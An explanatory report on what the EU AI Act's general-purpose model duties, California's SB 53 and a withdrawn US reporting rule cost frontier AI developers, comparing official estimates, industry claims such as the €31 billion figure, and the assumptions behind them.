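# What frontier AI testing and safeguard rules cost developers to comply with

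## What the laws require and what counts as a compliance cost

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They can write, program and reason across many subjects, and some of these abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Two laws now require developers of these models to assess such risks, document their findings and maintain safeguards that limit harm, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs. One is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and regulates general-purpose AI models in Chapter V. The other is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025.

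There is no agreed figure for what compliance costs, partly because both laws impose open-ended duties rather than a fixed list of tests with known prices. Another reason is that "compliance cost" can mean a safety department's whole budget, or only the few weeks of work the department would have skipped without the law.

### Who the laws cover, and since when

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Every provider must provide some basic documentation, and stricter duties apply to a "model with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). These are single arithmetic steps, and both laws use their total to measure a model's size.

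It is uncertain how many firms will face the EU's stricter duties. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of those rules. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) put the number of models above the threshold at about 33 in July 2025. The two numbers are closer than they look because one provider can have several models. The drafters also cited estimates of hundreds of such models within a few years. Any industry-wide cost total therefore depends heavily on which count it uses.

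California sets its threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law does not cover models below that threshold, however capable they are. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but they do not need a safety framework.

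SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The EU duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. Fines influence how much a developer will spend to be sure that it has complied, though they are not themselves compliance costs. The European penalties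 give a large firm much more reason to be cautious.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for biometric identification, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the central duties for general-purpose models or the dates they apply. Any savings attributed to the postponement therefore concern the high-risk rules rather than those duties.

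Two of the changes affect frontier developers. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code of practice is adequate, rather than approving the code by a formal legal act. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, also gained sole authority over most AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, which would include many chatbots. If it finds that such a system breaks the rules, it can recover the full cost of its supervision from the company.

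### The European duties

The lightest European duties are paperwork, and they apply to all providers under Article 53. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* summarises them as technical documentation, a public summary of the training content and a copyright policy. A standard form covers the model's architecture, training data, intended uses and energy consumption, among other things. The provider keeps this documentation for ten years and, under the EU's voluntary code, has 14 days to answer requests from companies that build on the model. Staff must collect and check the information, but they do not have to run new experiments on the model.

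Article 55, which covers only models with systemic risk, is where the expensive work lies. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, it has four parts. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
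- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These phrases are short, and a provider could spend very different sums to meet each one. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, defines them more specifically. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance, so it still bears the underlying cost. Prović also expected non-signatories to face closer scrutiny.

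Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer first writes a safety framework explaining how it assesses and manages severe risks. The framework must define measurable risk tiers and describe the safeguards each tier would require. The developer then assesses every model for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must either add safeguards and reassess the model or withhold it.

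Testing takes up much of this process. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model could help cause severe harm. It may be a set of exam-style questions, or it may be an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully, is another of the Code's examples. The Code does not make any single method compulsory, but it does set conditions that push the price up:

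- Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it tools.
- The evaluation team needs suitable expertise, for which the Code's examples include a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field.
- The team needs enough computing power and engineering support to repeat its runs and fix faults.
- It also needs enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

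The chapter uses "state of the art" throughout, and the glossary defines it as going beyond best practice. The amount that paid for an adequate evaluation in 2025 may not be enough in 2027, either because testing methods have advanced or because more capable models need harder tests, so a fixed estimate of the cost per model goes out of date.

Independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the developer, with adequate access, information and time, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and must not raise any materially different risk scenario. A smaller or cheaper version of an existing model might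 well qualify, but a new flagship model usually would not, because companies release flagship models for their greater capabilities.

The second exception covers a developer that looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. It avoids the evaluator's fee but may need stronger safeguards to justify the release. After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models.

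The Code is more flexible on safeguards. Its examples include filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. The developer chooses among them, but the safeguards it chooses must withstand people who actively try to get around them.

The Code is more specific about security. A developer must at least be able to resist insiders and non-state attackers. The Code describes the non-state attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The measures it lists include encrypting the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), running background checks on staff and having a security team respond to breaches. A developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The security commitment does not apply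 to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

Finally, the developer reports to the AI Office. In a model report, which covers a single model's risks, tests and safeguards, it has to justify releasing the model and include all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An initial report on a serious incident is due within two days if a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Meeting a two-day deadline requires people and procedures in place beforehand, so this duty costs money even in a year without incidents.

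Some provisions reduce compliance costs. Developers don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still valid, and they may cover several closely related models in one report. Small and medium-sized companies can supply less detail and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation.

### California's reliance on the developer's own framework

SB 53 addresses many of the same issues by a different method. A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework on catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights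 and its use of third parties to assess risk.

California's law requires developers to describe their testing, but it does not prescribe any particular test or set a minimum number of testers or days. The contrast with Europe is clearest for external evaluation. A signatory of the EU Code must have it done unless an exception applies, while a Californian developer must explain its approach to outside assessment and state, in its report on each model, how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could satisfy the reporting duty by saying so, provided it had not committed to using them in its framework.

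A developer largely sets its own testing cost under SB 53, because the statute doesn't specify how demanding the promised tests must be. If the developer commits in its framework to an uplift study before every major release, it must run and pay for those studies, because failing to follow the framework is a violation. If it commits only to automated question sets, the legal minimum costs much less. However, the framework must address all ten subjects, and the developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it is carrying the framework out. The framework must also be public, so customers and critics can see if it is weak.

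Under this arrangement, a company also loses some freedom to cut its budget, which is a cost that will not appear in any invoice or count of working hours. Before the law, it could quietly drop a voluntary test that had become slow or expensive. Now it must either keep running the test or change its framework, and if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

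The remaining duties are mostly reporting. SB 53 calls its model report a "transparency report", in which a large developer must summarize its risk assessments and their results. The developer can do this in the system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, in most cases requiring that somebody has been hurt.

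Large developers must also send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. SB 53 also requires them to run an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns and to give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern.

### Total and incremental cost

Total cost is everything a firm spends on the activities that a law requires. Incremental cost is only what it spends because of the law, beyond what it would have spent anyway:

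*incremental cost = spending with the law − spending without the law*

The gap between them can be very large. Suppose a developer employs 20 people to test its models for dangerous capabilities, at $400,000 each including overheads, and spends another $2 million a year on computing for the tests. (These figures are invented.) It set up the team for its own reasons before either law existed. The laws then require it to present the results in a certain form and answer regulators' questions, so it hires one more person half-time.

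| | Spending with the law | Spending without the law | Incremental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | $8.0 million | $8.0 million | $0 |
| Computing | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $0 |
| Reporting to regulators | $0.2 million | $0 | $0.2 million |
| **All** | **$10.2 million** | **$10.0 million** | **$0.2 million** |

The same team can correctly be counted as a total cost of $10.2 million or an incremental cost of $200,000. A new company can use the total to work out what it must be able to afford, while the incremental cost better measures the burden the law has added. For a competitor with no evaluation team, the incremental cost would be the whole $10.2 million.

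Nobody can observe the middle column. If only the law stopped the developer from halving its testing budget in a year of fierce competition, the incremental cost that year is $5.2 million, even though nothing in the accounts has changed. Analysts must also decide how to treat work that companies took on voluntarily because they expected regulation. Including it in the baseline produces a lower cost estimate than attributing it to the law.

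Some evidence suggests that the baseline is high. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, though not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, and the companies say they already do much of this work. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares existing practice with each of the Code's safety and security measures. Such a comparison can indicate which measures are new to the industry, but not whether a company would have kept up the others without a law.

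### Paperwork, set-up costs and the number of models

Administrative burden is the cost of recording and reporting information. It excludes the substantive cost of testing or protecting a model. Article 55 imposes both costs by requiring a provider to conduct and document adversarial testing. In the example above, the $200,000 is administrative and the $10 million is substantive. An official estimate that covers only administrative burden may be accurate but omit nearly all of the compliance cost.

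Costs also differ in when they arise and what makes them grow. A firm writes its first safety framework once and reviews it every year. Evaluations and model reports recur with each model, so their total cost grows with the number of models.

| Duty | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 (large developers) | Cost grows mainly with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed at least every 12 months | Reviewed at least once a year | The firm |
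| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Full round before release, lighter tests throughout | As the developer's framework provides | Each model |
| Model report | Before release; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | With each new or substantially modified model | Each model |
| Security of model weights | Continuous | As the developer's framework provides | The firm |
| Incident reports | After each serious incident | After each critical safety incident | Each incident, plus standing readiness |

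A simple formula puts these together. If *S* is the one-off cost of setting up, spread over *n* years, *F* is the yearly cost for the firm, *c* is the cost per model and *m* is the number of models released in a year, then:

*yearly cost = S/n + F + m × c*

In another example with invented figures, compliance costs a developer $3 million to set up, spread over three years, plus $2 million a year for the firm as a whole and $1 million per model. A developer that releases four models a year spends $7 million a year, or $1.75 million per model, while one that releases a single model a year spends $4 million. Multiplying the single-model developer's cost by four would give $16 million, more than twice what the four-model developer actually spends.

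Developers have some choice in how many models they count, so two companies with similar products could arrive at different numbers. Under SB 53, a developer sets out in its own framework when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. The EU Code ties updates to material changes in a model's capabilities or use, which also leaves room for judgement.

The two laws also overlap. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by the evaluator METR written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, draws on both laws, which suggests that one document can cover much of what both require. Developers can also use the same evaluation results in a European model report and a Californian one. Adding together separate cost estimates for each law would count the shared work twice.

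## The European Commission's cost figures

The Commission's main cost figures for the AI Act date from April 2021, when it proposed the law. They cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or grades students, rather than general-purpose models. Politicians and trade associations still quote them in debates about the whole Act, often without stating the assumptions behind them.

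### Hours multiplied by a wage

The figures come from a study that the Commission ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) used the Standard Cost Model, a common method for estimating what a rule costs businesses. The analyst lists the tasks that a rule creates, assigns each a number of minutes and multiplies the total time by an hourly wage, then adds the cost of purchases and extra staff.

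The team took its task times from standard tables that the German government developed with its Federal Statistical Office. The tables list the minutes each kind of administrative task takes at each level of difficulty. The team decided which tasks the AI rules would create and how difficult they were, so the results are its own estimate.

It priced five requirements that the Commission had set out in an earlier policy paper. For the requirement on training data, tasks such as checking the data and correcting errors add up to 5,180.5 minutes, or about 86 hours. At €32 an hour, that comes to €2,763. All five requirements together cost €29,277 a year for an average system:

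*343 hours × €32 + €12,800 for extra staff + €5,000 for security testing + €500 for data ≈ €29,277*

The team assumed that an average system costs €170,000 to develop, which makes the yearly compliance cost 17.22% of the investment. It based this figure on commercial websites that put the price of a customised AI system at $100,000 to $300,000. The team thought the exact value mattered little because it had asked experts to judge the compliance costs relative to it.

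To extend the estimate to the whole market, the team assumed that compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs. A system that costs €340,000 to develop counts as two "AI units" and costs twice as much to bring into compliance as a system of one unit. This simplifies the arithmetic but is doubtful for some tasks, since reading the law takes about as long for a cheap system as for an expensive one.

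The €32 wage drew the most direct criticism. It is the EU average for the information and communication sector, and most of the experts at a workshop on the estimates said it was too low for AI specialists. In response to similar feedback, the team said that the critics worked in Europe's more advanced economies, so an EU average was a reasonable reference point. That accounts for wage differences between countries, but the sector average also includes many people who are not AI specialists. Because staff time makes up about four-fifths of the estimate, doubling the wage to €64 would raise the yearly cost to about €53,000, or 31% of the investment.

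The estimate also leaves out the sales a company loses while it waits for certification and the cost of external legal advice. The team found legal rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour but could not yet estimate how many hours a company would need.

### The separate cost of a quality management system

Providers of high-risk systems also need a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for controlling how they develop and check their products. Renda and colleagues estimate that creating one costs €193,000 to €330,050, including the paperwork and outside review for a first product. Maintaining it costs €71,400 a year, of which €62,400 pays for one full-time employee. A company that only needs to upgrade an existing system would spend €117,750 to €174,800 upfront.

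These numbers rest on two interviews with one expert in health software at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees bringing a single medical device to market. The team then presented his estimates at a workshop, where six of the 11 respondents considered them the most realistic. That is thin evidence for a figure that has been so widely reused, including in an independent estimate for frontier models.

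The team also adjusted the figures for smaller companies by treating about half of most costs as fixed and scaling the rest with the number of staff. A company with 50 employees and no existing system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year.

### How 17% became 4–5%

The European Commission used the study for its own impact assessment but estimated a much lower cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system. It first excluded two of the five requirements from the supplier's costs. The Commission argued that robustness and accuracy would cost nothing extra for companies that follow normal business practice, because they have to make sure their products work anyway. Human oversight is mostly a running cost for whoever uses the system, and the Commission listed it separately at €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

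| Requirement | Study's estimate per system | Included in the Commission's figure for suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | Yes |
| Provision of information | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, the user pays |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, normal business practice |
| **All five** | **€29,277** | **€10,780 counted** |

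The Commission then cut the remaining sum by about a third, because companies already do some of this work and would learn to do the rest more cheaply. This left €6,000 to €7,000, which the Commission described as roughly 4–5% of the €170,000 investment, although it is closer to 3.5–4%.

The reduction of a third resembles one in the study, which estimated existing practice rather than measuring it directly. The study ranked industries by how heavily they use data. It assumed that the information technology industry, which ranked highest, already did half of the required work, and that other industries would move towards that level by 2025. These assumptions reduce the average cost by 36%, to €18,629 per system. The official estimate of incremental cost therefore depends on a guess about what companies would do without the law.

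The Commission based its economy-wide estimate on a forecast of up to €65 billion of AI investment in the EU in 2025. If the law covered every AI system, compliance at 4–5% of investment would cost about €3 billion. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to count as high-risk, so it put the total at €100 million to €500 million. It regarded this as a maximum because companies that sell risky products tend to take extra care anyway.

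The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts the cost of verifying compliance at a further 2–5% of investment in high-risk AI. The full assessment left out the cost of building a quality management system from scratch, on the grounds that companies facing outside assessment would already have one.

### No official figure for general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Negotiators added those rules after the Commission had finished its impact assessment. The supporting study, the impact assessment, its executive summary and the Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act contain no official estimate of what the rules cost. The Commission made no new impact assessment for the 2025 proposal because it considered the amendments technical. The duties for models with systemic risk therefore appear to have become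 law without an official cost estimate, though one may exist in another document.

The high-risk figures cannot be used to estimate the cost of the general-purpose rules. Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would apply only to products sold to end users, and would affect developers further up the supply chain only through those products. The general-purpose rules apply directly to the companies that make the underlying models, and the study left those companies out.

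The 2021 documents also lead to widely different cost estimates for models as large as frontier models. For a hypothetical model that costs €100 million to develop, the compliance cost is €29,277 a year if the model is treated as one product, €17.2 million using the study's 17%, and €4 million to €5 million using the Commission's 4–5%. The highest estimate is almost 600 times the lowest, and the documents give no reason to prefer any of them for a frontier model.

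The work also differs from frontier model testing. The closest requirement is robustness and accuracy, which includes tests with inputs designed to make a system fail. For outside security services such as red-teaming, the team allowed 30 hours at about €200 an hour, which it entered as €5,000 rather than €6,000. An evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice may need a team of specialists for 20 business days, and a developer has to evaluate at least four kinds of severe risk. The Commission also removed the robustness and accuracy requirement from its total as normal business practice.

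There is a similar gap for security. The study includes €30,000 for setting up an information security system at a company of 100 people, but a frontier developer that follows the Code has to protect its model weights against attackers who might spend up to €1 million on a single operation.

### The €31 billion claim

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-industry American think tank ITIF, published a far higher estimate. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) projected that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The center put the yearly cost to businesses at €10.9 billion by 2025, before counting effects such as lower productivity growth.

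CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), written by the study's research team, objects that the Center misused the study. It suggests that the Center probably multiplied the 17% compliance cost by the highest forecast of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. The study's yearly projections for that case add up to €31.3 billion over those five years, which supports this explanation. The match is not perfect, since the projection for 2025 alone is €11.4 billion rather than €10.9 billion.

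CEPS named two errors. The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. Even for those systems, the 17% figure doesn't account for what companies already do. The Commission made the same points to Tech Monitor, a technology news site, and called the costs "largely overstated".

Mueller replied that the 10% was arbitrary. By his count, industries that make up as much as 35% of the European economy fell under the high-risk label, and regulators could extend the list later. The Commission answered that the law applies the label to particular uses within an industry. In education, for example, software that assesses students is high-risk, but most other software in a school is not. The team behind the study accepted that other researchers could reasonably challenge its 10% figure.

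The study's highest investment forecast makes it possible to see how much each assumption matters:

| Share of AI investment covered | Deduction for existing practice | Total for 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | €31.3 billion |
| 100% | Yes | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | No | €11.0 billion |
| 10% | No | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Yes | €2.4 billion |

The disagreement is mostly about what share of AI the law covers. Existing practice matters much less over these five years, because the study assumes that most industries would catch up only towards the end. Even if all AI in the industries Mueller counted were high-risk, the cost would be about €11 billion, roughly a third of his headline figure.

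According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, Mueller also said that his total included the cost of quality management systems. Commission staff replied that counting them would be "misleading", because most companies that make AI systems already have one. Mueller's explanation is hard to reconcile with the study's arithmetic, since its projection reaches €31.3 billion without the cost of these systems. Adding that cost properly would require an estimate of how many companies would have to build one, which the study does not include.

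Mueller told Tech Monitor that if companies already made their systems accurate and robust, there was less need for the law. The Commission replied that protecting people's safety and rights could not depend on the goodwill of companies. Both positions are compatible with a low average cost. If most companies already do this work, the law costs them little. The few that do not would pay nearly the full amount, and the law would do the most good by changing what they do.

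The Center also claimed that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS suggested that the Center had added the highest set-up cost of a quality management system, €330,000, to the first year's upkeep of €71,400. The addition is correct, but the figures are for the Philips expert's company of 100 people, and the Center applied the total to businesses with up to 50. The study's highest estimate for a company of 50 is €319,000.

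Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, used this number to claim that the cost would cut an average small or medium-sized company's profits by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. His claim compares the cost of the most expensive first year with one year's profit of €1 million. In later years, the upkeep of €71,400 would equal about 7% of the same profit.

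Nearly five years later, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) still repeated both claims, the 40% loss of profits and the 20% fall in investment. Bonefeld-Dahl was arguing for looser rules on behalf of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE. The article never explained the €31 billion in its headline and instead put the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year.

By then the period covered by the €31 billion estimate had ended, and the high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply. Some companies had no doubt spent money preparing for them. But neither the Center's total nor the Commission's range of €100 million to €500 million measures what companies had actually paid by 2025, because both assumed that the rules would already be in force.

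### Savings from the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, projected that simpler rules would save about €297.2 million to €433.2 million. The Commission called these initial estimates. They combine savings in administrative burden for businesses, national administrations and the public, and the Commission did not say whether the savings were yearly or one-off. They are therefore not directly comparable with the 2021 cost estimates.

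The proposal does not divide the total among its measures, but several of them would clearly reduce paperwork or put it off:

- The high-risk rules would start to apply only when technical standards or other support tools were available.
- Companies somewhat larger than the EU's limit for small and medium-sized firms could also use simplified documentation.
- Providers would no longer have to register a system used in a high-risk area if they had concluded that it posed no high risk, for instance because it did only preparatory work.
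- Companies would lose their general duty to make sure that staff understand AI, and the Commission and national governments would promote such knowledge instead.
- Providers of high-risk systems could choose how to plan their monitoring after a product's release, without following a standard EU plan.

These measures mostly help companies that make or use AI systems, and the first, third and fifth concern the high-risk rules. A frontier developer might save money if it also sells high-risk AI systems, such as a recruitment tool built on its own model. The Commission estimated the savings for its proposal, so savings under the final regulation may differ.

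The proposal contained little for general-purpose models beyond the changes to codes of practice and supervision that became law in 2026. The European Commission expected to need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, 15 of whom it could move from other work. It also proposed letting developers process sensitive personal data, under safeguards, to find and correct bias in their models. None of these changes reduces the testing duties for models with systemic risk.

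## American official figures and estimates in working hours

The official fiscal analyses of California's SB 53 estimate the law's cost to the state but not to developers. American officials have come closest to estimating developers' costs with a count of working hours for a federal reporting rule, which the government proposed in 2024 but never put into force.

### SB 53 in the state budget

In August 2025, a month before the governor signed SB 53, legislative staff estimated that it would cost the state's Department of Justice about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that (Assembly Committee on Appropriations, *SB 53*, 2025). The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff positions, including attorneys and IT specialists. Another $2.5 million would go towards planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. The committee gave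 no total for some other costs, such as extra court cases and the labor commissioner's work on whistleblower complaints.

Developers pay none of these costs directly, and the committee did not estimate what developers would spend on safety frameworks, model reports or tests. The largest item, CalCompute, is unrelated to compliance.

The August version of the bill would also have required every large developer, from January 2030, to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had substantially followed its own safety protocol. This could have been expensive, because developers would have had to pay the auditor and have staff collect evidence. The Legislature dropped the requirement before the final vote. Cost estimates for earlier versions of SB 53, or for other bills with a yearly audit, may therefore include an expense that the law does not impose.

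Late amendments also moved incident reporting from the Attorney General, who heads the Department of Justice, to the Office of Emergency Services. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the last analysis before the bill became law, still repeated the August figures. It counted the review of incident reports as a Department of Justice cost and gave no figure for the Office of Emergency Services.

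The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 filled that gap by including $618,000 a year for two positions at the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The Department of Justice would still get eight positions, at $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year afterwards, bringing the total for both agencies to about $2.8 million in 2026–27. In March 2026, the subcommittee's staff recommended that legislators hold both requests open, so these amounts are only proposed.

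The state's costs are a poor guide to a developer's costs, because two public employees can run a system for receiving risk summaries, while each summary may be based on months of work by a company's evaluation team.

The final Senate analysis also reproduces arguments about the burden on companies, though neither side gave a number of hours or dollars. The bill's sponsors called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If so, the bill adds little cost, even if the total cost of compliance is high. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, objected to an "impractical level of detailed planning and documentation" and warned of a heavy burden on startups. The association also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that is not in the final law, so at least part of its letter seems to address an earlier version. The final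 law's revenue threshold exempts small startups from the safety framework.

### A ballot measure with fees for developers

A proposed California ballot measure would affect companies' accounts more directly. It would create a seven-member California AI Safety Commission with its own staff. The commission would register frontier AI companies, review their plans for preventing harm and certify them each year. In limited circumstances, it could delay an increase in a model's capabilities.

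In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) and the state's Department of Finance estimated that the measure would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, at least several times what the governor requested to administer SB 53. Registration fees, annual assessments and penalties would generally cover the cost, so the companies would pay most of it.

The annual assessment could reach 0.5% of a company's revenue from California, although for some companies the commission would base it on their spending on AI research in the state. A company assessed on $2 billion of Californian revenue would pay up to $10 million a year. This would clearly be an incremental cost, which is less clear for the cost of testing.

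The estimate covers only government costs, not what companies would spend on writing the required plans, hiring evaluators or waiting for permission to expand a model's capabilities. The Legislative Analyst's Office noted that companies might change their research or investment decisions in response to the requirements, which would affect tax revenue, but it did not estimate by how much.

### The federal estimate of 5,000 hours

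In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, proposed regular reporting by companies that train very large models or own very large computing clusters. The proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), used the same threshold for models that SB 53 later adopted, 10^26 operations. It would have worked in three steps:

- Every quarter, a company would email the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months.
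- The bureau would reply with questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. They would cover its training activities, its protection of model weights and the results of its red-teaming, among other things.
- The company would have seven days to answer any requests for clarification and 14 days to complete an incomplete response.

A company with nothing to report could simply confirm this by email, and after seven such quarters it could stop.

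The bureau estimated that all of this would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Dividing the total by 15 gives the figure that most commentators use:

*5,000 hours ÷ 15 companies ≈ 333 hours per company per year*

This comes to about 83 hours a quarter, or roughly two weeks' work for one person. The bureau did not say how it calculated the 5,000 hours, and it did not convert them into dollars. The average also includes companies that only own computing clusters, which would presumably have had less to report than companies that train models.

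The average hours per company depend on how many companies exceeded the thresholds. If only five had, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) described 333 hours as the maximum per company, but it is the lowest possible average, because it comes from dividing the total by the largest possible number of companies.

The federal figure does not directly apply to California's SB 53. The regular reports that SB 53 requires developers to send to the state cover only the internal use of models, a narrower subject than the federal questions. SB 53 also requires a safety framework and model reports, which the federal rule did not.

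### Objections to the estimate

Several trade groups told the bureau that 5,000 hours was too low. CCIA argued in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) made the same point more mildly in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). Both groups wanted reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter. The Chamber of Commerce asked for annual reports.

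The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had surveyed its members, gave the most useful explanation. It said a company would need information from the teams that run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them, and forecast customers' demand for computing, and that lawyers would have to support all of these teams. This is plausible, and an estimate that counts only the time spent writing the answers would miss much of that coordination.

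None of the three groups gave its own figure, which makes their objection hard to assess. Some of their members may have had relevant records, because the bureau had already sent AI companies a mandatory survey on similar subjects in January 2024. The groups were also arguing for less frequent reporting, so they had a reason to describe the burden as heavy.

Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, took nearly the opposite view, that the rule required little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months. That fits the quarterly notice but not the bureau's follow-up questions, which Bullock himself pointed out could cover almost anything related to safety. He also noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had objected to mandatory reporting itself in its comments. Anthropic asked for reports twice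 a year and more time to answer questions, and OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardized information relevant to national security.

The only dollar estimate came from outside the industry that the rule covered. Peko Wan, co-chief executive of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, suggested that companies could face staff costs of $570,000 to $815,500 a year, according to PYMNTS's *Proposed Commerce Dept AI Rule Could Hike Costs for Small Businesses*. Even Wan's lowest figure for one company is higher than the cost of the bureau's 5,000 hours for the whole industry, which would be about $503,000 if lawyers did all the work at $100.61 an hour. Wan was also discussing startups and small businesses, whereas the bureau expected the rule to reach only well-resourced technology companies.

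The rule implemented President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and lost its basis when President Trump rescinded that order on his first day in office in January 2025, as the law firm Quarles recounts in *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI*. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, lists the rule as a proposal that the government had not finalized. No company therefore spent a year complying with it, so nobody can check the 333 hours against experience.

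### How reliable official hour counts are

Federal agencies have to estimate how much paperwork they impose on the public, and their estimates are often poor. For its report *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 requests to collect information. It took the 50 with the largest estimated burdens from each of four agencies: the tax service and the departments of agriculture, health and transportation.

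The auditors found that 76 of the 200 requests did not convert hours into dollars. The White House budget office requires this conversion but had approved all 76. The auditors also found large errors that the agencies' own reviews had missed. One request understated the burden by as much as $270 million, and another overstated it by more than 12 million hours.

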